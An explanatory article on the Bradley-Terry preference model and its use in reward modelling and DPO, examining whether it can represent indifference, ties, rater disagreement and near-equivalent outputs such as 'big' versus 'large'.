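# Bradley-Terry preference models and indifference between equivalent outputs

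## The Bradley-Terry model and how reward models are trained with it

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical rule that turns judgements like "A is better than B" into a numerical score for each item. Its early uses were in chess tournaments and taste tests. Developers of language models now use it to train reward models, which are networks that score text. These scores then serve as the training signal for a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models as the most common kind.

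Suppose a user asks a chatbot how elephants keep cool, and the language model produces two outputs, "They flap their big ears" and "They flap their large ears." A rater is asked which is better. She thinks they are equally good, which is called indifference, but the form has no option for a tie, so she picks the second. The dataset records her click as a win for "large", in the same format as a win for a true answer over a false one. What should a reward model learn from that click, and can the Bradley-Terry model represent a rater who has no preference? The answers depend on the model's formula, the loss used to fit it to data, and how the scores are used to train the language model.

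### Strengths and scores

In its original form the model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The chance that a rater prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is the share of $i$ in the two strengths combined:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. An item of strength 30 beats an item of strength 10 just as often, because only the ratio of the strengths matters.

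Strengths must stay above zero, which is inconvenient for a network whose output can be any number. The usual remedy is to write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and to work with the score $r_i$, which can be negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the second form:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\Delta$ is the score difference. The two forms are the same model. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

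| Score difference Δ | Chance of preferring the higher-scored item | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |

Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every $\Delta$ and every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. With language models, the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare outputs to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Developers therefore have to choose the zero point by hand. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it shifted the scores so that replies written by people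 averaged 0 (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The unit of the scale, however, can be determined from the data. Doubling every score turns a 73% preference into an 88% preference, and enough comparisons will distinguish the two.

### Taste tests and random noise

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, for chess, in 1929. Bradley's own interest came from food testing. Sweetness and smoothness have no natural measuring scale, and a taster's palate tires, so it is easier to give tasters two samples at a time and ask which is better.

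One way to understand the formula goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described comparison as a noisy reading of an inner scale. Each item has a fixed location on the scale. Each time a person tastes it, random noise moves the sensation up or down, and the person reports whichever of the two sensations came out higher. Thurstone's noise followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, pointed out that a different density of very similar shape, the squared hyperbolic secant, leads exactly to the Bradley-Terry formula. In terms of scores, the rater prefers $i$ to $j$ whenever

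$$r_i - r_j + \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from that density (now usually called the logistic distribution) for every judgement. The scores stay put and the judgements wobble. When two scores lie far apart, the noise rarely reverses their order; when they lie close together, it does so often.

Bradley called the noise assumption sufficient for the model but said it did not appear to be necessary. A good fit to the formula is therefore compatible with raters having a fixed inner score plus noise, but it does not show that they do. It is also weak evidence about the exact shape of the noise, since Thurstone's version and the Bradley-Terry version give very similar results in practice.

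### The likelihood and the loss

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded judgements were most probable. Let $a_i$ be the number of comparisons that item $i$ won and $n_{ij}$ the number of times raters compared $i$ with $j$. If the judgements are independent, and if every one of them names a winner (the model has no outcome for a tie), their joint probability, or likelihood, is

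$$L = \frac{\prod_i p_i^{\,a_i}}{\prod_{i<j} (p_i + p_j)^{\,n_{ij}}}$$

The 1952 paper had an example with roast pork from hogs on three diets, in which a taster compared each pair of diets five times. For one taster, the first diet won seven comparisons, the second five and the third three. The strengths that maximise the likelihood are 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, so on the score scale the first diet is about 0.58 above the second, and the second is the same distance above the third. With these strengths, the taster prefers the first diet to the second 64% of the time and to the third 76% of the time. Over five comparisons with each, the first diet's expected number of wins is seven, the same as the number observed. At the maximum, every item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If one item wins every comparison, its estimated share of the total strength goes to 1 and all the others go to 0,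 which makes the score difference infinite.

Unlike a taste test, where each of a handful of items has its own strength and a fair number of comparisons, a preference dataset for a language model has many thousands of texts, most of which raters see in very few comparisons. Giving each text a separate strength would be useless because the next output will be new, so the reward model computes the score from the text. In the standard design Lambert describes, developers attach a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's final internal state into one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. Since the same weights score every text, training on a judgement about elephants' ears can also change the scores of replies about houses or debts that contain "big" or "large".

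The likelihood of the dataset is now the product of $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the average of their negative logarithms, and so the loss for a single comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right),$$

with $\Delta$ taken as chosen minus rejected. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen output leads by 2 points. It is 2.13 when the chosen output trails by 2.

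The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, follows by differentiation:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})\,\left(\nabla_\theta r_{\text{chosen}} - \nabla_\theta r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down. The factor in front sets the size of the push, and it equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected output winning. This probability is 0.88 if the rejected output scores 2 points higher, 0.50 if the scores are equal, and 0.12 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher. The factor shrinks as the chosen output's lead grows but never reaches zero. For a pair with a single recorded winner, a larger lead always means a lower loss. In practice, the lead is limited because other comparisons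 affect the same weights and because training stops. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

The loss has no term for how strongly the rater preferred the winner. When raters do record this, developers mostly discard it and keep only the winner. For Llama 2, however, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a clear preference required a wider gap than a slight one. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

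### From comparisons to a trained language model

InstructGPT used the full sequence, and later systems have elaborated on it more than replaced it. Ouyang and colleagues began with a language model they had already trained to imitate human-written replies. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between 4 and 9 outputs at a time, over some 33,000 prompts. Ranking 4 outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking 9 gives 36, so the contractors produced comparisons quickly.

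The researchers then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, using the loss given above. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so it is questionable to treat them as independent judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They prevented this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. In a separate check, they trained reward models on four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose judgements they had trained on.

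In the last step the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its scores rise. Left alone, that process would drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. With $\pi$ for the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

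$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the outputs that $\pi$ produces. It is zero only when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only there. It also stops the language model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

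This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The best language model therefore takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescales. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels against $Z(x)$, so the choice of zero point doesn't change the optimum either. Reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum, because computing $Z(x)$ exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible texts.

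In current practice, this sequence is one part of a longer training process. Lambert places preference training between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He describes the preference stage as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A preference between "big" and "large" is of this kind.

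### Direct preference optimization

The exact solution also offers a way around the separate reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the one that nobody can compute, but it is the same for both outputs to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their scores. It drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and called the method direct preference optimization, or DPO:

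$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the language model itself. The implied score of an output is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the advantage is simpler and more stable training, without fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

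The gradient has the same form as for the reward model, including the factor that shrinks once the pair is in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. At the first step of DPO, the language model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the score difference is zero and the factor is 0.50. The rater's click on "large" then changes the language model directly, raising the probability of "They flap their large ears" relative to the version with "big".

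## What the model says about two equally good outputs

The click on "large" recorded a preference that the rater did not have, and it is tempting to blame the model for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the Bradley-Terry model's limitations: the model can't represent "equally good" and forces a strict preference. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model has two outcomes for a comparison of A and B: A wins, or B wins.
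2. A rater who holds A and B equally good must therefore name a winner anyway, or the developers must leave her judgement out.
3. Training on a named winner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's.
4. So the trained reward model prefers one of two outputs that the rater holds equally good.

Steps 1 to 3 are right. On step 2, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) observes that the standard setup accepts only two labels and so discards pairs that raters call tied. Step 4 does not follow, because it treats the effect of one label as the result of training on many.

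The conclusion that "Bradley-Terry cannot express indifference" is also ambiguous. It might mean that two outputs can't get equal scores, that training won't make their scores equal, or that the model can't predict a tie. The formula allows equal scores but doesn't include ties as an outcome. Whether training produces equal scores depends on how many labels there are and how the network generalizes from them across similar pairs.

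### Two outputs can have equal scores

If "big" and "large" have the same score, then $\Delta = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the model predicts that raters who have to choose will split evenly. This prediction is right if indifferent raters pick at random, but real raters often don't. In Bradley's account of the formula, the two outputs have the same position on the inner scale, and noise alone decides each judgement.

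The logistic function rises everywhere, so only a score difference of zero gives exactly 0.5. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticize the model for always giving the stronger item the better chance unless the two have exactly the same strength. This matters less than it may seem, because small score differences give probabilities close to 0.5. At $\Delta = 0.01$ the predicted split is 50.25 to 49.75, and it would take more than 100,000 raters to tell that from an even one.

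A variant of the model can predict 0.5 over a range of score differences, not just when the scores are equal. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that must never fall but may have flat stretches. A flat stretch at 0.5 can result from a lack of data as well as a lack of preference. Since a higher score no longer guarantees a better chance of winning, the paper recommends ranking items by the sum of their predicted chances of beating each of the others.

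Equal scores imply that raters split evenly between two outputs and that both outputs do equally well against any third one. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B but prefer A to C 80% of the time and B to C only 60% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three rates. If raters compared each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.28 above B and predict that 57% of raters prefer A to B, rather than the observed 50%. This is not much of a problem for synonyms, since swapping "big" for "large" should hardly change how a reply does against a third one.

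Score differences also add up along a chain of outputs. If each of ten successive rewordings raises the score by 0.1, the model predicts that a rater will choose each rewording over the version just before it 52.5% of the time, and the last version over the first 73% of the time. A rater may be indifferent at every step but still prefer one end of the chain to the other, and the model can represent this only by giving the steps small, non-zero score differences.

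### The model cannot predict a tie

For every score difference,

$$\sigma(\Delta) + \sigma(-\Delta) = 1.$$

The probabilities that A wins and that B wins sum to one, so *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lists the probability of a tie under Bradley-Terry as zero. This holds even when $\Delta = 0$. A dataset with any recorded ties would have a likelihood of zero under any scores, so developers have to remove or convert the ties before fitting the model.

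Suppose a form has a "tie" button. On one pair, 80 of 100 raters press it and the other 20 split 10 to 10. On another pair, nobody presses it and the raters split 50 to 50. If the developers drop the ties, the fitted score difference is 0 for both pairs. The model has no number that could record the difference between them. (An even split can also come from raters who disagree strongly, which is a separate problem.)

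A common workaround is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that this breaks the model's assumption of two possible outcomes per comparison, but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths. Ties can therefore inform the scores even though the model never predicts one. This may be enough for a reward model, because the language model's training uses the scores, not a forecast of how often raters would press "tie".

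### Coin-flip labels pull the scores together

Suppose many raters compare A with B, and a share $p$ of them picks A. With $\Delta$ as the score of A minus the score of B, the expected loss per label is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta}\right) - p\,\Delta.$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, the predicted share minus the actual share. The slope is negative when the prediction is too low and positive when it is too high, so for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 the loss has a single minimum, at $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. Solving for the score difference gives the log-odds:

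$$\Delta^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 75% of raters pick A, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.10. At 55% the best difference is 0.20, and at 50% it is 0, where the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. No reward model can average a lower loss than that on random 50/50 labels.

The size of the individual pushes explains why. Suppose "large" scores 1 point higher than "big". The next click on "large" widens the gap with a factor of 0.27, the probability that the reward model gives to "big" winning. The next click on "big" narrows the gap with a factor of 0.73. If both clicks are equally common, the gap shrinks until the scores, and therefore the factors, are equal. Each label does push the two scores in opposite directions, but step 4 of the argument leaves out that labels that go against the current order push harder.

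Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The expected Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the raters' actual preference rate for a pair and the rate the model predicts, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If some set of scores reproduces all the actual rates, minimising the loss recovers those rates, and two outputs that raters prefer equally often get equal scores.

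The theorem covers only the pairs that raters compare. It also needs rates that some set of scores can reproduce, unlike the rates for A, B and C above. One way to satisfy that condition is to draw the winning output and the losing output independently of each other for each prompt. The score of an output is then, up to a constant,

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ is its frequency among winners and $p_-$ its frequency among losers. Under this condition, a reply with "big" can be ten times as common in the data as the same reply with "large" and still get the same score, as long as it is ten times as common among the losers too.

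DPO has the same minimum. Chen and colleagues point out that if the true preference rate for a pair is 0.5, the ideal language model keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities for the two outputs. For example, if the reference model wrote "big" three times as often as "large" and the labels favor each word half the time, the ideal trained model still writes "big" three times as often, even though the two words have equal scores.

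### Few labels give a noisy estimate

All of this concerns averages over unlimited labels. With $n$ labels on a pair, of which $k$ favour A, the estimate is $\log\big(k/(n-k)\big)$. For a truly even pair, the observed share $k/n$ varies around 0.5 with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The log-odds curve has a slope of 4 at that point, so the standard error of the score difference is about

$$4 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

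With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated $\Delta$ is 0.20 when the two outputs are equally good. A split of 55 to 45 is then an ordinary result, and it gives an estimate of $\Delta = 0.20$. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 10,000 labels on the same pair.

| Labels on an even pair | Chance of an exactly even split | Chance that all labels agree | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
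| 1 | 0% | 100% | no finite estimate |
| 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | about 1 (rough) |
| 10 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 8% | practically 0 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 0.02 |

When two outputs are equally good, more labels bring the estimated score difference closer to zero but make an estimate of exactly zero less likely. An exact zero is impossible with an odd number of labels. Checking whether the two fitted scores are identical will therefore detect indifference less often as labels accumulate. A better test is whether the difference is small compared with its standard error.

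At the other extreme, a pair with only one label has no disagreement in its data, so the fitted preference can be infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted difference between the first and third options plus infinity. It loses with probability 0.27, which makes the difference minus infinity and ranks the third option best. If two equally good outputs were compared once in this way, each would win with probability 0.5, and the fit would show an infinite preference for whichever one won.

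Zhu and colleagues also recall the standard result that the estimates converge to the true scores as labels accumulate, if the proportions in which raters compare the options stay fixed. But rare comparisons can cause large errors when the dataset size is fixed. For any fixed size above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount.

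The general condition for finite estimates goes back to a 1957 paper by Ford. As Butler and Whelan state it, the estimates are finite only if the items cannot be split into two groups where the first group won every comparison with the second. If every output appears in one comparison with one label, putting the winners in one group and the losers in the other always gives such a split. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, the data do not constrain the difference between their scores. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* traces a fault in DPO to the related problem that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are not always unique.

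### The network has to average over similar pairs

In reward modelling, each output usually appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between the replies of two language models. The arena data it cites had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ outputs, but the number of random comparisons needed to estimate $N$ separate scores grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. Training works only because the same weights score every text. Statisticians call this approach Bradley-Terry regression and used it in the 1970s for items whose scores depend on measured properties.

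Suppose there are 500 pairs of outputs, each from a different prompt, and the two outputs in a pair differ only in whether they use "big" or "large". Each pair has one coin-flip label. With a separate score for every output, the fit would give 500 infinite differences, about half in each direction. If the network instead adds a single number $w$ to the score whenever "large" replaces "big", all 500 labels are used to estimate $w$, and its standard error is $2/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.09. A 260 to 240 split in the labels would then give a score difference of 0.08 for every such pair.

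Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases. The relevant number is how many labels there are on pairs that the network treats as alike. For a common swap such as "big" and "large" this may be thousands, and for a rare one it may be ten, with a standard error of 0.63. The LessWrong post *Calibrating indifference* raises the concern that a rater who sees no difference may reward a random pattern, which training will then generalise. This concern is fair for rare patterns, but random choices on common patterns mostly cancel out.

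Near-identical outputs have another property that limits the damage from a stray click. Because the score layer is linear, the score difference is

$$\Delta = w \cdot (h_A - h_B),$$

where $h$ is the network's final internal state and $w$ is now the list of weights in the score layer. If the network represents the two texts almost identically, $\Delta$ is small unless the weights are very large. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the updates are small as well. The gradient for the score layer is the probability given to the rejected output times the distance between $h_A$ and $h_B$. The gradient for the rest of the network has a similar bound if the representations change smoothly with the weights. When they grouped pairs with almost the same prediction error, the gradient still grew with the distance within each group.

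Xie and colleagues regard this as a defect. Two solutions to a coding problem may be identical except for one fatal mistake, and if the reward model misranks them, it gets only a weak signal to correct the error. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between representations and the smallest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution by this distance, relative to a running average. It improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings.

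For synonyms, the same remedy would strengthen the updates from random labels, because distance alone does not show whether a small edit matters. The ordinary loss does not protect against false reward gaps either, because the labels that would close an existing gap between two near-identical texts also produce weak updates.

### A small false difference costs almost nothing

Suppose the labels on a pair are coin flips but the reward model gives the outputs a score difference of $\Delta$. Its expected loss exceeds the minimum by

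$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) - \log 2 = \log \cosh\frac{\Delta}{2} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{8}.$$

This is the divergence in Pukdee and colleagues' theorem for a true rate of 0.5. It is tiny near zero because it grows there with the square of the difference. A false difference of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the minimum loss of 0.69, and a difference of 0.2 adds 0.005. Only larger errors add much more, with an increase of 0.12 at a difference of 1 and 0.43 at a difference of 2.

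Other pairs can easily offset an increase of 0.005 in the loss. If a pair has a clear winner that leads by 1 point, widening the lead to 1.02 lowers that pair's loss by slightly more than 0.005. If "large" happens to occur more often in careful, well-argued replies, raising the score of every text that contains it may slightly lower the loss on many clear pairs, while the false preference this creates between synonyms adds very little to the total loss. This can happen even if every rater who compared the synonyms was indifferent and chose at random.

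The error is also hard to detect. Over 100 coin-flip labels, a false score difference of 0.2, which is one standard error at that sample size, lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.5 on average. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is unaffected, because a model that always favours "large" agrees with half the coin flips, as does one that always favours "big", whatever the size of the gap. To find such differences, an evaluator has to compare the scores of equivalent texts directly.

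### Is the order of outputs all that matters?

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that exact probabilities were never the point. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, because its job is to identify good ones. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true scores would do just as well. In the conference version of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, write the requirement as

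$$\big(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2\big)\big(r_1 - r_2\big) > 0$$

for any two distinct outputs, where $r$ is the true score and $\hat r$ the learned one. They call this order consistency.

Their experiments support this for one use of reward models. They drew 500 outputs for each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and evaluated the pick with a stronger reward model. This method, best-of-500, depends only on the order of the scores. In about 12,000 runs, they compared Bradley-Terry with a simpler classifier that predicts separately whether each output is a winner. The classifier generally did better, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. A reward model can evidently be useful without modelling the probability of each comparison.

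However, no reward model can satisfy the requirement for two equally good outputs, because if $r_1 = r_2$, the product is zero whatever the learned scores are. If the requirement is relaxed to "greater than or equal to zero", every reward model satisfies it for such a pair, including one that scores "large" 5 points above "big". Sun and colleagues also say that the requirement implies $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. This version requires tied outputs to have exactly equal learned scores, because a function gives equal results for equal inputs. The three versions agree as long as no two true scores and no two learned scores are equal.

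Reward models also learn little about ranking from pairs of similar quality. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues scored ten outputs per prompt and kept the two in the middle of the ranking to get such pairs. Reward models trained on simulated labels for these pairs often failed to improve the selected outputs. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap in quality, which suggests that ordinary preference data contain many near-ties.

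How much a false order matters depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-500 selection, wrongly preferring "large" doesn't reduce quality, since the two replies are equally good. But selection ignores the size of the gap, so if the two best candidates differ only in that word, "large" wins every time, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or 5. When training penalizes departures from the reference model, the size of the difference matters as well as its sign, because the optimal language model multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. An increasing transformation of the scores can therefore change this optimum, even though it wouldn't change which reply best-of-500 selects. For example, doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

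## What an even split between raters can mean

Equal scores predict an even split between raters, and an even split in the data leads to equal scores. But raters can split evenly for reasons other than indifference. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the question about elephants, and 50 choose each. At least four states could produce this result:

- Every rater is indifferent. The replies differ only in "big" and "large", and everyone picks at random.
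- The raters disagree. One reply is two sentences long and the other fills a page. Half the raters strongly prefer the short one and half strongly prefer the long one.
- One reply is slightly better, but the difference is too small for anyone to notice.
- The replies are good in different ways. One is a precise account of blood flow and the other is a funny story for children, and the raters cannot weigh these merits against each other.

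The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of zero to all four.

### Indifference and strong disagreement look the same

If all 100 raters are indifferent, each picks A with probability 0.5. Now suppose instead that 50 raters score A 4 points above B, and the other 50 score it 4 points below. A rater in the first group picks A with probability 0.982 and a rater in the second with probability 0.018. The overall rate is

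$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-4) = 0.5.$$

The result would be the same with 1 point or 10 in place of 4, because $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ always sum to 1. In both populations, the best-fitting score difference is 0 and the lowest possible average loss is 0.69. If the model were given each rater's group, it could fit a separate score difference for each group, and the loss for the divided population would fall to 0.09.

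If the dataset contains one label from each of many randomly drawn raters and no information about who they are, every label is a fair coin flip in both populations, so no method can tell the populations apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context", such as the rater's identity. In the paper's basic setup, a rater who prefers A counts as 1, a rater who prefers B counts as 0, and an indifferent rater counts as ½. The preference rate is the average, so a hundred indifferent raters give the same rate of ½ as fifty who prefer A and fifty who prefer B.

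An even split doesn't show that the two outputs have the same average score. Suppose a quarter of the raters score A 4.6 points above B and pick it 99% of the time, while the rest score it 0.68 below B and pick it 34% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons, but its average score is 0.64 higher. This happens because the minority has a much stronger preference than the majority, and each vote records only which output the rater picked.

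Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this kind of error has no upper limit. They construct two populations that both prefer A to B one third of the time. In one, every rater scores B 0.69 above A. In the other, half the raters mildly prefer A, and the other half score B higher by an arbitrarily large amount. Both populations produce the same data, so any method must give the same answer for both, although their average scores can differ by any amount. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that no method can always rank outputs by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons between every pair.

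Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority who need the grant. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the benefit to the minority outweighs the small inconvenience to everyone else.

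### Differences too small to notice

Theories of preference have usually assumed that indifference is transitive: if someone is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, she is also indifferent between A and C. R. Duncan Luce challenged this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose she has 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups because she can't taste the difference, but she prefers the first cup to the last, which has five cubes.

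Luce described such preferences with a structure he called a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a score and a person prefers A to B only if

$$r_A - r_B > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference she can notice. If the scores are closer together than that, she is indifferent.

Equal scores are always transitive, unlike the coffee drinker's indifference. If a modeller gave each pair of neighbouring cups the same score, all 401 cups would have the same score, and the model would predict an even split between the first and the last. The modeller can avoid this by giving neighbours slightly different scores. In the chain of rewordings, twenty steps of 0.05 give the higher-scored wording a predicted 51% preference between neighbours and 73% between the two ends.

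Comparing neighbours is an inefficient way to find such a difference. Detecting a step of 0.05 at two standard errors takes about 6,400 labels on that pair, while detecting a difference of 1 between the ends takes only about 20. The same method can check whether raters are indifferent between "big" and "large". An evaluator could write a long reply that uses "big" ten times and ask raters to compare it with a copy that uses "large" instead. If each swap has a tiny effect in the same direction, the effects should add up.

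Small steps do not reproduce a sharp threshold exactly. Suppose there are only three cups, and the rater notices the difference between the first and the third but not between neighbours. She picks at random between neighbours and always prefers the first cup to the third. If she compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76 apart. The model then predicts a rate of 68% for neighbours, where the true rate is 50%, and 82% for the ends, where it is 100%. The order is right, since the first cup really is closer to her taste, but the model overstates how often she can tell neighbours apart. (Some preference models with ties include a threshold of this kind.)

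### Outputs that are hard to compare

In the fourth state, a rater might find neither the account of blood flow nor the funny story better, without thinking they are equally good. Philosophers call two such items incommensurable. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay for instance, would be better than the musical one, but Raz thought it would not be.

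Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, and premise 3 would be false. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. Luce gave a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

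Philosophers disagree about what follows. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the two items can still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". Gustafsson (2013) replies that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others think one of the ordinary relations holds but people don't know which. For a reward model, the dispute matters less than the pattern of choices, because on any of these views a rater might not prefer A+ to B.

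The argument works as a test on outputs. If a rater is indifferent between the "big" and "large" replies, correcting a misplaced comma in one of them should make the rater prefer it. Correcting a comma in the account of blood flow improves it, but probably doesn't settle whether it is better than the funny story.

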